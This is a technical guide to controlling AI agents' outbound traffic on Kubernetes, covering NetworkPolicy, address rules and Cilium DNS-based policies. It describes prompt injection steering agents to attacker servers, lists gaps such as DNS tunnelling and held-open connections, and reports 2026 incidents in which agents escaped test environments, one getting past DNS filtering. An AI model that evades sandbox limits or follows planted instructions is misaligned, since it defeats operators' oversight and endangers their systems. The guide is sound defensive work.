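# Controlling the outbound traffic of AI agents on Kubernetes

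## Why an agent's outbound traffic needs its own rules

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications in containers across a group of machines called a cluster. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks an action, such as a shell command or a web request, and receives the result, until the task ends. Egress is the traffic an application sends out, whether to the internet, to other applications in the same cluster or to the cloud provider's internal addresses. Kubernetes allows all egress unless a rule restricts it.

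For most agents, that default is far too permissive. Consider a coding agent that receives a repository and a bug report, edits the code, installs the Python packages that the tests need and runs the tests. It needs to reach only four destinations: a model API, github.com to clone the repository, pypi.org for the Python package index, and files.pythonhosted.org for the package files. An operator can list these before the agent starts, and the list will rarely change. It is hard to turn into a rule, though, because the standard Kubernetes policy identifies external hosts by IP address and the list consists of domain names.

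### Pods, labels and the network plugin

A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes deploys. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines it as one or more containers with shared storage and network resources. Each pod runs on one node, a physical or virtual machine in the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking*, every pod has its own IP address, and its containers share that address and communicate with each other over localhost.

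Network policy applies to a whole pod. If the program that calls the model API is in the same pod as the shell that runs the model's code, the shell can also reach the model API and anything else the program may contact. The agent pod is the pod that holds an agent's tools and model-written code, and the only safe assumption is that everything in it is untrusted.

A namespace is a named group of objects in a cluster that lets administrators grant permissions and set quotas per team or per customer. Labels are key-value pairs, such as `app: agent`, that operators attach to pods and namespaces. Policies select pods by label rather than by address because when Kubernetes replaces a failed pod, the new pod has a new address but gets the same label from its template. Unless an operator segments the network, every pod can reach every other pod on any node and in any namespace, so putting pods in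 separate namespaces doesn't block traffic between them.

Kubernetes relies on a Container Network Interface (CNI) plugin to move packets. The plugin gives each pod an address from a range that must not overlap with the ranges for nodes and services, as Kubernetes' *Cluster Networking* explains. Some plugins also enforce network policy on each node, but others do not. A cluster without enforcement still accepts a NetworkPolicy, the standard object that allows traffic by label, namespace, address range and port, but Kubernetes' *Network Policies* states that the object has no effect without a controller that implements it. An operator can therefore define a full set of policies while the cluster's traffic remains unrestricted.

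### One HTTPS request in four steps

Suppose the coding agent runs `pip install requests`. Pip sends a request for `https://pypi.org/simple/requests/`, a page that lists the package's files. The request goes through four steps, and a filter has different information at each one.

A connection to pypi.org begins with a DNS lookup. The pod sends a query for the name to its configured DNS server, normally the cluster's own, which is usually CoreDNS running in separate pods. CoreDNS answers for names inside the cluster and forwards other queries to an outside resolver. (With default settings, the pod first tries the name with the cluster's suffixes added, so the server's log will show several failed queries before the real one.) The answer contains one or more IP addresses and how long the client may keep them. A filter at this step can read the full hostname and its addresses. It has no information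 about any connection that follows, and a program that already has an address can skip the lookup.

A DNS query is also an outbound message. The name in it travels to whichever server is responsible for that domain, so someone can send data to the domain's owner by encoding it in lookups under that domain, a technique known as DNS tunnelling. KodeKloud's *Running AI Agents Safely Inside Kubernetes*, a guide from a training company, lists unrestricted DNS as a common mistake and advises operators to let pods query only CoreDNS. This advice is good but incomplete, because CoreDNS forwards queries for names it doesn't serve, so queries can still leave the cluster through it unless the operator also limits which names it will forward.

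Once pip has an address, it opens a TCP connection to port 443. A filter can now match on the protocol, destination address and port, and a filter running on the node can also match on the pod that sent the packet. The packets that set up the connection do not contain the hostname. It cannot be reliably inferred from the address either, because a large site may use many addresses and change them without notice, and a single address at a content delivery network may serve thousands of unrelated sites. Clusters often rewrite a packet's source address on the way out, so a firewall further along may receive packets with only the node's address and be unable to distinguish the agent's pod from others on that node.

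The hostname reappears in the TLS handshake, which sets up encryption. The client's opening message includes a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), which holds the hostname so that a server with many sites can present the right certificate. This field is normally unencrypted, so a filter that lets the TCP connection open can read a name such as "pypi.org" and then forward or block the traffic. But the client in the agent's pod writes the field, and untrusted code there can put any name in it while connecting to any address. A filter that checks only the SNI therefore can't verify where the traffic is going. A newer TLS extension, Encrypted Client Hello, also hides the real name from anyone between the client and server when both support it.

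pip sends the HTTP request only after the handshake, so the method (GET), the path (`/simple/requests/`), the headers and, in other requests, the body are all encrypted. To read them, a filter has to end the TLS connection itself and open a second one to the server. This works only if the pod trusts a certificate authority that the operator controls.

The gain from doing so is modest for pypi.org but large for github.com, because anyone can open an account there. A rule that allows github.com lets the agent clone the team's repository, but it also lets the agent push the same code to a stranger's repository. Git sends a POST request in both cases, so the HTTP method doesn't distinguish them, but the path ends in `git-upload-pack` for a fetch and `git-receive-pack` for a push. Filters at the first three steps can't read the path.

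Pip then repeats the whole sequence for files.pythonhosted.org to get the package file. The main mechanisms for controlling egress divide up by the step at which they get their information:

| Step | What a filter can match on | Mechanisms that use it |
|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | Hostname and the addresses in the answer | FQDN rules (rules on a fully qualified domain name), which turn DNS answers into lists of allowed addresses |
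| TCP connection | Sending pod, destination address, port | NetworkPolicy |
| TLS handshake | Hostname in the SNI field | Egress gateways (shared proxies through which a service mesh sends outbound traffic) and proxies that do not decrypt |
| HTTP request | Method, path, headers, body | Egress proxies that decrypt TLS |

### What changes when the workload is an agent

A web server or a database makes the connections that its programmers wrote into it. Somebody can read the code and configuration, list the destinations and treat any other connection as a sign of a break-in. An agent's destinations depend on what the model outputs during the run. An agent told to fix a failing test may connect to a documentation site, a package mirror or a forum, so an unfamiliar host in the log may be legitimate. Alerts on unusual traffic are therefore weaker evidence of a break-in, and operators have to rely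 more on rules that block connections before they open.

The agent may also act on instructions that its operator never gave. A language model receives its task and the material it reads as one stream of text, and an attacker can plant commands in a web page, email or document. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is LLM01 in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's catalogue of risks in AI applications. In KodeKloud's example, an agent is asked to summarise work tickets, and a planted instruction makes it contact an internal banking API or an attacker's server. A coding agent constantly reads material that could carry such instructions, including bug reports from strangers, comments in other people's code and error messages from newly installed packages. KodeKloud advises treating any agent that takes in outside content as partly under an attacker's control, even when all of its users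 are honest.

The agent also writes scripts and runs them with no human review, and installing a Python package from source can execute any code its author put in the build step. A system prompt that forbids contact with outside hosts may influence what the model does, but it cannot stop a script that is already running from opening its own connections. Programs can also ignore settings inside the pod, such as the environment variables that point them at a proxy. The filter therefore has to be somewhere that code in the pod cannot change it.

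Agents can reach outside systems even when no attacker is involved. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their agents had done so from test or training environments. OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions, while the other three companies blamed misconfigured test environments that were still connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI also reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past its DNS filtering, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

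The Associated Press reports that industry critics attribute many of these events to security lapses at the companies rather than to anything new about the agents. For someone who runs a cluster, it hardly matters who is right, because a missing rule and a rule with a gap are both failures of egress control, whatever software the laboratories used to run their environments. The OpenAI cases also show that a capable agent that is stuck on its task may look for a gap, so a gap may not stay unnoticed for long.

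### What an unrestricted pod can reach

Kubernetes allows every outbound connection from a pod unless a policy restricts the pod's egress. Without such a policy, the coding agent can reach four kinds of destination.

Without outbound rules, code in the pod can send the repository, or any credentials it finds, to any internet host that will accept them, and it can attack third parties from the operator's own address. KodeKloud's guide ranks egress control as the highest-impact control in the stack and calls its absence the biggest mistake teams make with a first agent. The guide gives no incident data, so the ranking is best read as a practitioner's judgment. Its reasoning is sound within limits. With an allowlist, even a fully hijacked agent cannot send data directly to an unlisted server, but it can still send data to a listed host such as github.com.

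An agent can also reach other pods in its cluster, including any other agents. Internal databases, dashboards and queues often run with weak or no authentication because their operators assume that only trusted programs can reach them. An agent pod in the same cluster makes that assumption unsafe. A firewall at the edge of the cluster doesn't help, because traffic between pods never passes through it. The coding agent needs only one internal destination, the cluster's DNS service.

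Pods inside the cluster can also reach the Kubernetes API, which administrators and programs use to create, read and delete everything the cluster runs. Connecting alone gives a pod little access, because the server permits requests according to the pod's service account, the identity it presents. But an agent that edits Python files has no reason to connect.

The last is the metadata endpoint, a link-local address (typically 169.254.169.254) where a cloud machine can get information about itself and, in many set-ups, credentials for the cloud account. KodeKloud lists it, along with other pods and the API server, among the places a breached agent may move to. Operators can easily leave it open by accident. To allow the internet but nothing internal, an operator might permit all addresses except the three private ranges, which begin at 10.0.0.0, 172.16.0.0 and 192.168.0.0. Link-local addresses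 fall outside those ranges, so the metadata endpoint needs its own exclusion.

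## What NetworkPolicy can express and why a hostname is not in it

NetworkPolicy is the obvious first tool for cutting off those destinations because it is part of the standard Kubernetes API and a policy of about ten lines can block almost all of a pod's outbound connections. It handles traffic between pods well, but it is a poor fit for the coding agent's list of hostnames.

### How egress rules combine

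A pod can open any outbound connection until a NetworkPolicy in its namespace selects it and lists `Egress` among its policy types. From then on, the pod can open only connections that match an egress rule in some policy that selects it. Replies to an allowed connection pass without a separate rule.

If several policies select the same pod, it can make any connection that at least one of them allows, regardless of their order. Suppose a platform team permits the agent pod only DNS, and a developer adds a second policy for that pod that permits port 443 to every address. The pod can now reach any HTTPS server, and adding another NetworkPolicy cannot block that access. Anyone who can create NetworkPolicies in the agent's namespace can therefore open its outbound traffic.

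Each egress rule has a `to` list of destinations and a `ports` list, and a connection must match an entry in both. A `podSelector` under `to` picks pods by label in the policy's own namespace. A `namespaceSelector` picks every pod in the namespaces that carry a given label, and an entry that sets both selectors picks only the matching pods in those namespaces. An `ipBlock` covers destinations outside the cluster. It takes a CIDR range (a block of addresses written as a prefix, such as 203.0.113.0/24) and an optional `except` list of smaller ranges to leave out. A port can be a number, a name or a range.

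When both ends of a connection are pods, the sender's egress policies and the receiver's ingress policies must both allow it. So the owner of an internal database can block connections from agent pods even if nobody has restricted the agent's namespace.

### A default deny with an exception for DNS

This policy blocks all egress from a namespace called `agents` except lookups to the cluster's DNS service:

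```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-all-but-dns
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
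      port: 53
```

The first two lines give the type of object, and `metadata` gives its name and the only namespace the policy applies to. The empty `podSelector` selects every pod in that namespace, including pods added later, whatever their labels.

The `policyTypes` line makes the policy restrict only outbound traffic. According to the Kubernetes API reference, a policy without this field always applies to ingress, and applies to egress only if it contains an egress section. A policy meant to block all egress has no such section, so omitting `policyTypes`, which is easy to do, would block inbound connections and leave outbound ones open.

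The `egress` section has one rule with one destination, which is pods labelled `k8s-app: kube-dns`, the usual label on CoreDNS pods, in the namespace `kube-system`. NetworkPolicy has no field for a namespace's name, but Kubernetes puts the label `kubernetes.io/metadata.name` on every namespace and does not let anyone change it, so the rule can match on that label. A hyphen in front of the inner `podSelector` would split the entry in two, allowing traffic to every pod in `kube-system` and to any pod in `agents` with the DNS label. `kubectl describe` shows how Kubernetes parsed the entry.

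The last lines list both protocols because the `protocol` field defaults to TCP and most DNS lookups use UDP, so `port: 53` alone would break ordinary lookups. A rule with no `to` list matches every destination, so deleting the `to` block would let the agent query any DNS server on the internet and avoid any limits the operator had set on CoreDNS.

With this policy in place, the agent pod can look up pypi.org but can't connect to the address it gets. If the operator removes the whole egress rule, the lookup fails too, because a default deny also blocks DNS. The Kubernetes documentation includes a caution about this.

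Some traffic gets past even a policy that denies everything. A pod can always reach the node it runs on, so the agent can reach any service listening there. A deny-all policy is guaranteed to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP (a less common transport protocol). Whether it blocks other protocols, such as the ICMP that `ping` uses, depends on the network plugin. ICMP packets can carry data, so it is worth testing whether `ping` can reach outside hosts from the agent pod. Pods that run with `hostNetwork` share the node's address. Most plugins can't distinguish these pods' traffic from the node's and so don't apply policies to them, which is why an agent pod should never use that setting.

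A network plugin takes time to process a new policy, and a pod created before it finishes may start unprotected. The Kubernetes API doesn't show when processing is finished, but after that every new pod is filtered from the start. The operator should therefore create the namespace's policy well before the first agent pod. The allow rules may take effect slightly after the block, leaving a new pod briefly without network access, so an agent that clones a repository on startup needs to retry. If the operator tightens a policy during a run, some plugins will close connections that the new rules forbid, and others will leave them open. Deleting the pod ensures that these connections are closed.

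### Why a name does not fit

A destination in a NetworkPolicy can contain only the three fields described above, `podSelector`, `namespaceSelector` and `ipBlock`. None of them takes a hostname.

Kubernetes can match on pod labels, even though packets don't carry them, because it keeps a record of every pod's labels and address. The network plugin follows that record as pods come and go, so it can turn `k8s-app: kube-dns` into a current list of addresses and compare each packet with the list. The cluster has no such record for a hostname such as pypi.org, because the domain's owner controls the addresses and may give different clients different answers.

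If Kubernetes looked up a hostname only once, when an operator saved the policy, the stored address could become outdated because DNS answers expire. Wirewiki's *anthropic.com A records from 2026-05-27 to 2026-06-28* (2026) lists an address with a lifetime of 300 seconds, obtained from the domain's own servers. Repeating the lookup every five minutes would help with expiry, but different clients could still receive different addresses. PyPI runs on the content delivery network Fastly, which describes a scheme in which DNS directs PyPI's users to different addresses according to their internet provider. A lookup from an administrator's laptop, or from the machines that run the Kubernetes API, may return an address that the agent pod never receives.

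A hostname rule has to use the addresses that the pod itself received from DNS. Some component must therefore read the pod's DNS traffic and pass those addresses to the packet filter, and NetworkPolicy defines no such component. Several network plugins supply one, along with their own policy objects. Kubernetes' *NPEP-133* proposes a domain-name field for ClusterNetworkPolicy, the newer cluster-wide object that administrators write.

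### The official list of missing features

The documentation for Kubernetes 1.36 lists ten things that NetworkPolicy cannot do. External hostnames are, oddly, not among them.

Of these limits, the lack of an explicit deny probably matters most for agents. The closest substitute is the `except` list, which only narrows the `ipBlock` it belongs to. Suppose one policy lets a pod reach all addresses except the metadata endpoint, and a second, written for a monitoring tool, lets it reach the whole link-local range. The pod can reach the metadata endpoint, because the exception in the first policy doesn't limit the second. An operator also can't set a default for all namespaces. A team that creates a namespace for each customer or agent run has to create a default-deny policy in every one, and any namespace it forgets is open. ClusterNetworkPolicy has a deny action and can apply to every namespace.

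NetworkPolicy also produces no log of the connections it allows or blocks. This matters for agents because a refused connection is useful evidence. A coding agent that tries an unlisted host forty times may have a broken dependency, or may be following instructions planted in a bug report. Operators have to get these records from the plugin, if it keeps them. There is also no built-in way to list what a given pod can reach, so when several policies apply to a pod, operators have to work out the union of what they allow by hand or find a separate tool.

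NetworkPolicy cannot force traffic inside the cluster through a common gateway. An operator can allow traffic only to the gateway, so that a program that doesn't use the gateway fails to connect. But the policy doesn't redirect that program's packets, so either the program must be configured to use the gateway or another component must redirect them. The Kubernetes documentation suggests a service mesh or a proxy for gateway routing and for anything that involves TLS, such as matching the hostname in the handshake or checking a certificate.

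The remaining limitations are smaller. A policy can't select a node by its Kubernetes identity or a Service (a stable address in front of a group of pods) by its name, though it can use CIDR ranges for nodes and labels for the pods behind a Service. It can't block a pod's access to localhost or to its own node. Developers also can't request access through the API for someone else to approve.

### When nothing enforces the policy

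A NetworkPolicy takes effect only if the cluster's network plugin enforces it. The Kubernetes API server just checks that the policy is well formed and stores it. The plugin has to watch for policies and translate them into filters. ADMIN Magazine's *Kubernetes networking in the kernel* names Flannel as a plugin that does not support NetworkPolicy, so policies stored in a cluster that relies on Flannel have no effect.

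Nothing in the cluster warns the operator that a policy is not being enforced. The policy is created successfully, and `kubectl get networkpolicy` lists it just as it would on a cluster that enforces it. The object has no status field, so a plugin has no standard place to report that it has applied the rules.

Enforcement can also be partial. The `endPort` field extends a rule from one port to a range, but a plugin that doesn't support it applies the rule only to the first port. This at least errs on the side of safety, because it blocks too much traffic.

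The only dependable check is to try a connection that the policy forbids. The operator should also try the same connection from a pod that no policy selects, because a timeout can have causes other than the policy.

### The coding agent's list written as addresses

On a cluster that does enforce policy, an operator might try to write the coding agent's four destinations as address ranges. The model API looks like the easiest. Assume the agent uses Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic's *IP addresses* gives two IPv4 ranges on which its services receive connections and undertakes not to change them without notice. They go into one more egress rule:

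```yaml
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 160.79.104.0/23
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 153.61.224.0/22
    ports:
    - port: 443
```

One engineer's experience suggests that allowing a provider's published address range wouldn't work. rig-research's *Pitfall* describes a change that the engineer shipped and reverted on 22 April 2026. The change added 160.79.104.0/21, a range that Anthropic publishes, to a default-deny policy, and every call to the model API failed. According to the write-up, clients connect to Cloudflare, a content delivery network, at addresses that begin with 162.159, and never directly to Anthropic's range. Cloudflare then passes the traffic on.

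Later evidence suggests that the rule above would have worked in July 2026. That month, metamaggi reported in *Reproducible outbound connection resets to external API from iad region*, a support thread on the hosting platform Railway, that api.anthropic.com resolved to a single address, 160.79.104.10. That address is inside both the first of Anthropic's two ranges and the larger range that rig-research had allowed. Wirewiki's June lookup returned the same address for anthropic.com, the company's main site. The API's address may have changed between April and July, the engineer's cluster may have received a different answer, or something else in the policy may have caused the failure, such as a missing DNS exception, which would have produced the same symptom. The write-up includes neither the full policy nor the output of a lookup, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Its general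 claim that a site behind Cloudflare is never reachable at its owner's addresses is also too strong, because Cloudflare lets enterprise customers bring their own address ranges or have static ones.

The engineer's choice of range shows another easy mistake, which is to use a provider's outbound addresses instead of its inbound ones. Anthropic lists 160.79.104.0/21 as the source of requests that its own systems send, and tells customers to add that range to the allowlists of services that Claude connects to. An agent's egress is the provider's inbound traffic, so the operator needs the inbound list. Here the outbound range happens to contain the first inbound range, but not the second. With another provider, a rule built from outbound addresses could miss the API entirely. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* lists the addresses from which OpenAI's products send requests, not the addresses for reaching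 its API.

Even a correct list of addresses has to be kept up to date. Anthropic's *Inbound IP addresses*, an earlier version of the same page, had only the first of the two IPv4 ranges. A rule copied from that version works until Anthropic starts to answer DNS lookups with an address from the second. Pingoru's *Connection failures for organizations restricting GitHub access by IP address* (2026) records an 18-hour incident in May 2026 when Anthropic's outbound addresses changed and Claude Code could lose its connection to GitHub at organisations that admit only listed addresses. Those lists filter inbound traffic, but an outdated egress list would fail in the same way.

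An address range is also less specific than a hostname. In March 2026, urlert's *160.79.104.10* listed anthropic.com, claude.ai and code.claude.com at that one address, so a rule written to allow the model API also lets the agent pod reach claude.ai, a public chat service.

The code host is harder to allow by address. GitHub publishes its ranges through an API, but it changes them from time to time and does not recommend allowing traffic by address. The list isn't exhaustive and may omit services such as Git LFS, which stores large files, so an agent could clone a repository and then fail to fetch the large files it refers to. The list also includes ranges the agent doesn't need, such as those of the machines that run GitHub's hosted build jobs, which take their addresses from shared infrastructure. An operator who imports the whole list allows the pod to connect to all of those machines.

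This approach fails for the package index, PyPI, because PyPI shares its IP ranges with other sites. In the Python forum thread *What are de IP ranges for connecting to Pypi.org*, a user asked which ranges to open, and someone replied that PyPI uses Fastly and pointed to Fastly's documentation. Fastly's *Public IP List* covers every range the company owns. A policy that allows those ranges lets `pip install` work, but it also allows connections to any other site that Fastly serves from them. An attacker could put a server behind Fastly and use it to collect code stolen from the agent, and the policy would allow the connection.

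Cloudflare's addresses raise the same difficulty, since all the hostnames it proxies share its ranges. rig-research cites rotation as well as sharing, but Cloudflare says that its ranges seldom change and that it publishes new ones before using them. A rule that allowed all the ranges would be quite stable, but it would also allow connections to an enormous number of unrelated sites, which is the more serious problem because updating the rule can't fix it.

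Operators can automate the updates. Cloudflare reports that some customers of its filtering product wrote scripts that continuously refreshed lists of destination addresses. A scheduled job in the cluster could do the same for NetworkPolicy by looking up each name and rewriting the `ipBlock` entries. If a DNS record has a 300-second lifetime, the job would have to run at least every five minutes, and some connections would still fail between an address change and the next run. The job would also have to use the same resolver as the agent. Even then, the policy would allow traffic to any other site at the same address.

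### Where address rules are the right tool

CIDR rules work well when the operator controls the addresses or when one organisation uses them for a single purpose. Examples include a licence server or database in the company's own data centre, and a company package mirror on a fixed private subnet. If the coding agent installs packages from the mirror, the operator no longer needs a rule for PyPI.

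A proxy with a fixed address is another. rig-research proposes routing all model traffic through LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to model APIs, and letting agent pods reach only that. If the proxy runs outside the cluster, an `ipBlock` with a single address is enough. If it runs inside, as rig-research suggests, the policy should select the proxy's pods by label. The write-up suggests allowing the proxy's stable Service address, but Kubernetes rewrites that address to a pod's address on the way, and whether this happens before or after filtering depends on the plugin. With the proxy in place, the agent's NetworkPolicy needs no hostnames, and the proxy checks them instead.

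Some agents need the open web, for example to do research on arbitrary sites. For these an allowlist is out of reach, and the useful job for a CIDR rule is to keep them away from internal systems:

```yaml
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 0.0.0.0/0
        except:
        - 169.254.0.0/16
        - 192.168.0.0/16
        - 172.16.0.0/12
        - 10.0.0.0/8
    ports:
    - port: 443
```

The first exception covers the metadata endpoint. DNS still works because the earlier policy allows it separately. The rule covers only IPv4, so it gives no IPv6 access to pods that the policy isolates.

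A rule that excludes private address ranges may still let an agent reach the Kubernetes API. Pods normally reach the API through a Service address, which is usually in a private range, but on some managed clusters the server behind that Service has a public address. If the network plugin checks the packet after the Service address has been replaced with the server's, it compares the public address with the rule and allows the connection. The operator should add the server's address to the rule's exceptions, then try to connect from the agent pod to confirm that the connection is blocked.

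## How a rule on a DNS name is enforced

To enforce an FQDN rule, a component must pass the IP addresses in a pod's DNS answers to the packet filter. Cilium, an open-source network plugin, does this with a DNS proxy on every node and filters packets with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. NPEP-133, which proposes a domain-name field for ClusterNetworkPolicy, would make similar behaviour part of a standard Kubernetes object.

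### A lookup and a connection in Cilium

The following policy gives the coding agent its four hosts. It is a CiliumNetworkPolicy, Cilium's own policy object, and the hostnames go in its `toFQDNs` field:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
  namespace: agents
spec:
  endpointSelector: {}
  egress:
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:k8s-app": kube-dns
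        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": kube-system
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - protocol: ANY
        port: "53"
      rules:
        dns:
        - matchPattern: "*"
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: api.anthropic.com
    - matchName: github.com
    - matchName: pypi.org
    - matchName: files.pythonhosted.org
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
```

The empty `endpointSelector` picks every pod in the namespace, and the egress section limits those pods to connections that some policy allows.

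When pip looks up pypi.org, the pod sends its query to CoreDNS as usual. Cilium's eBPF code redirects the packet to a DNS proxy inside the Cilium agent, the program that manages Cilium on that node. According to Cilium's design notes, the proxy is always running but gets traffic only when a rule has a `dns` section. If the operator leaves that section out and no other policy supplies it, lookups work but connections to the four hosts fail, because the filter never receives their addresses.

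The proxy compares the name with the `dns` patterns. The `*` here permits every name, so the proxy forwards the query to CoreDNS. When the answer comes back, the proxy stores the name, its addresses and the record's lifetime. Cilium then checks the name against the `toFQDNs` entries. Since pypi.org is one of them, Cilium gives its addresses a numeric identity and adds that identity to the kernel's table of destinations the pod may reach.

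The proxy holds back the answer while this happens. If the pod received it immediately, pip could send its first packet before the table was ready, and the filter would drop the packet. Many programs would retry, but according to Cilium's *Debugging*, some return an error and some applications then crash. By default, the proxy waits at most 100 milliseconds and then releases the answer even if the table isn't ready, so a first connection can still fail on an overloaded node.

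Pip now opens a TCP connection to the address it received. The kernel finds the identity for that address, checks that the port is 443 and lets the packet through. *Debugging* includes a log of the whole process for the command `curl cilium.io`. The proxy logs the answer 104.198.14.52 with a lifetime of 486 seconds. The filter then allows a packet to the same address under identity 16777217, and the address is all that connects this packet to the DNS answer.

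This policy should replace the `deny-all-but-dns` NetworkPolicy from the previous section. According to Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies*, a rule's conditions on content have no effect if a similar rule allows the same port outright. `deny-all-but-dns` allows port 53 to the same DNS pods outright, so keeping it could cancel any limits on lookups. A default-deny NetworkPolicy with no DNS exception can stay.

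The `matchName` field takes an exact name, and `matchPattern` takes wildcards. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* explains that `*` doesn't match a dot, so `*.github.com` covers api.github.com but not github.com or names more than one level down. The prefix `**.` covers subdomains at any depth. The risk of a wildcard depends on who can create names under the domain. For example, GitHub lets its users publish websites under github.io, so `*.github.io` would let the agent pod reach all of them.

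### When an address enters and leaves the list

Leaving ports aside, the rule for a new connection is:

```
A connection to address a at time t passes if
some answer (n, a, s, L) exists such that
    n matches an allowed name, and
    s ≤ t ≤ s + max(L, m) + g
```

Here *n* is the name in a DNS answer that contained address *a*, *s* is the time the proxy recorded the answer, and *L* is the record's lifetime in seconds. The operator can set a minimum lifetime *m* and a grace period *g*. By default, Cilium uses the lifetime from the DNS server and a grace period of zero. The grace period applies only if the pod opened at least one connection while the record was valid.

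Suppose PyPI's DNS record has a lifetime of 60 seconds and Cilium uses its default settings. The addresses below are from a range reserved for documentation.

| Time | Event | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The pod looks up pypi.org and gets 192.0.2.10 | Address .10 is allowed until 60 s |
| 1 s | pip fetches a page from .10 and disconnects | Passes |
| 20 s | PyPI's DNS starts to answer with 192.0.2.20 | Nothing changes on the node |
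| 40 s | A program reuses its cached answer, .10 | Passes |
| 75 s | The program reuses .10 again | Dropped, because the record ended at 60 s |
| 80 s | The pod looks up pypi.org and gets .20 | Address .20 is allowed until 140 s |
| 85 s | A long download from .20 begins | Passes |
| 140 s | The record for .20 ends | The download continues |
| 200 s | Another program connects to .20 without a lookup | Outside the formula, but Cilium probably lets it through |
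| 300 s | The download ends | Cilium can now remove .20 |

Drops like the one at 75 seconds are a common problem with long-running programs that keep DNS answers longer than they should. A 30-second grace period or a five-minute minimum lifetime would have let that connection through. However, either setting also keeps an address on the list after the site has stopped using it, when a cloud provider may already have given it to another customer. Short commands such as `git clone` and `pip install` normally do a new lookup each time they run, so the defaults should suit the coding agent.

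The connection at 200 seconds probably passes because Cilium keeps an address in the policy while a connection to it is open. Cilium re-enters the address in its cache as if a new lookup had returned it, and the kernel can't distinguish the download from another connection to the same address and port. So code in the agent pod may be able to keep connecting to an expired address as long as it holds one connection to it open.

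Cilium also removes expired addresses later than the formula implies, and its design notes describe expiry as imprecise. A clean-up job runs every minute, but an expired address stays on the list until a separate job has checked for open connections. That job's interval ranges from 30 seconds on a busy node to 12 hours on a quiet one, so the drop at 75 seconds might happen much later. An operator can cut off a host quickly by removing its rule, which also interrupts open connections.

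Cilium limits how many addresses it keeps for each name and pod. Past the limit, it discards the oldest addresses that no connection is using. *Layer 3 Policies* gives the default as 50, but Cilium's command reference lists 1,000, so the value is worth checking on the installed version. The limit matters mainly for large storage services, which can return a different address on almost every lookup.

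### Separate rules for lookups and connections

The `dns` lines control which names a pod may look up, and `toFQDNs` controls which connections it may open. An example in *Layer 7 Policies* allows lookups for every direct subdomain of cilium.io but connections to only some of them. A pod can therefore resolve anothersub.cilium.io but cannot connect to it. If an operator lists a host only under `toFQDNs`, the proxy refuses the lookup and the pod cannot reach the host.

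Some deployments resolve every name and block only the connection. In Cilium's tutorial *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, for example, a pod may connect only to api.github.com. When it sends a request to support.github.com, the name resolves, but the connection hangs until the test's five-second time limit. Other deployments refuse the lookup itself, so the program fails immediately with a name error.

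Allowing every lookup is easier to run than a strict list of names. Pods normally try the cluster's suffixes first, so a lookup for pypi.org may begin with `pypi.org.agents.svc.cluster.local`. A strict list doesn't include that name, so the proxy answers with the code REFUSED. Many DNS clients then try the next form of the name, but the one in musl, the C library in Alpine Linux images, stops after the refusal. `pip install` can then fail in an Alpine image and work in another image under the same policy.

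There are two good fixes. One is to set `--tofqdns-dns-reject-response-code=nameError`, which makes the proxy reply that the name doesn't exist, so musl continues its search. The other is to lower `ndots` in the pod's DNS configuration, the setting that determines which names get the suffixes first. Microsoft documents the same problem for its managed version of Cilium and suggests adding wildcard patterns that cover the suffixed names. A strict list also has to include any internal services the pod needs to look up.

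For an agent pod, the strict list is worth this trouble because it limits DNS tunnelling, the sending of data inside lookups. With `matchPattern: "*"`, the proxy passes any name to CoreDNS, and the `toFQDNs` rule doesn't stop the data because the pod never opens a connection to the outside host. The operator can replace the wildcard with the four names:

```yaml
      rules:
        dns:
        - matchName: api.anthropic.com
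        - matchName: github.com
        - matchName: pypi.org
        - matchName: files.pythonhosted.org
```

The proxy no longer forwards lookups for any other name. This makes it much harder to get data out through DNS, since the pod can't look up invented names under a domain that an attacker controls. The rule checks only the name, though, not other fields such as the record type. A wildcard such as `*.example.com` would let the pod look up invented names again, and whoever runs that domain's DNS could read them.

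The strict list works only if no other policy loosens it, because Cilium allows a lookup if any rule that applies to the pod permits it. Operators often add a `*` rule to log DNS traffic, and this overrides every narrower rule for the pods it selects. Operators don't need the `*` rule to log refused names, because the proxy also reports the lookups it rejects. For an agent pod, those reports are evidence of what the model or its scripts tried to reach.

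A lookup rule can't replace the connection rule, because a program that already has an address doesn't need DNS. One of OpenAI's agents got past DNS filtering in September. If blocked connections hang for too long, the operator can set `--policy-deny-response=icmp`, which makes Cilium report the destination as unreachable instead of silently dropping the packet.

### Which DNS answers to trust

Because Cilium takes its address list from DNS answers, anyone who can supply those answers can add addresses to the list. Cilium's *Threat Model* assumes that the cluster's DNS servers return correct answers, and warns that an attacker in a pod may be able to influence the policy if Cilium also accepts answers from other servers.

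The `toEndpoints` lines in the policy above restrict port 53 to the CoreDNS pods, so only CoreDNS can supply the addresses that Cilium allows. Without those lines, the agent pod could send a lookup for github.com to any DNS server on the internet. An attacker's server could answer with the attacker's own address, and Cilium would then allow connections to that address under the github.com rule. One example in *Debugging* has no `toEndpoints` lines, which may be fine for a demonstration but makes it a poor template for an agent pod.

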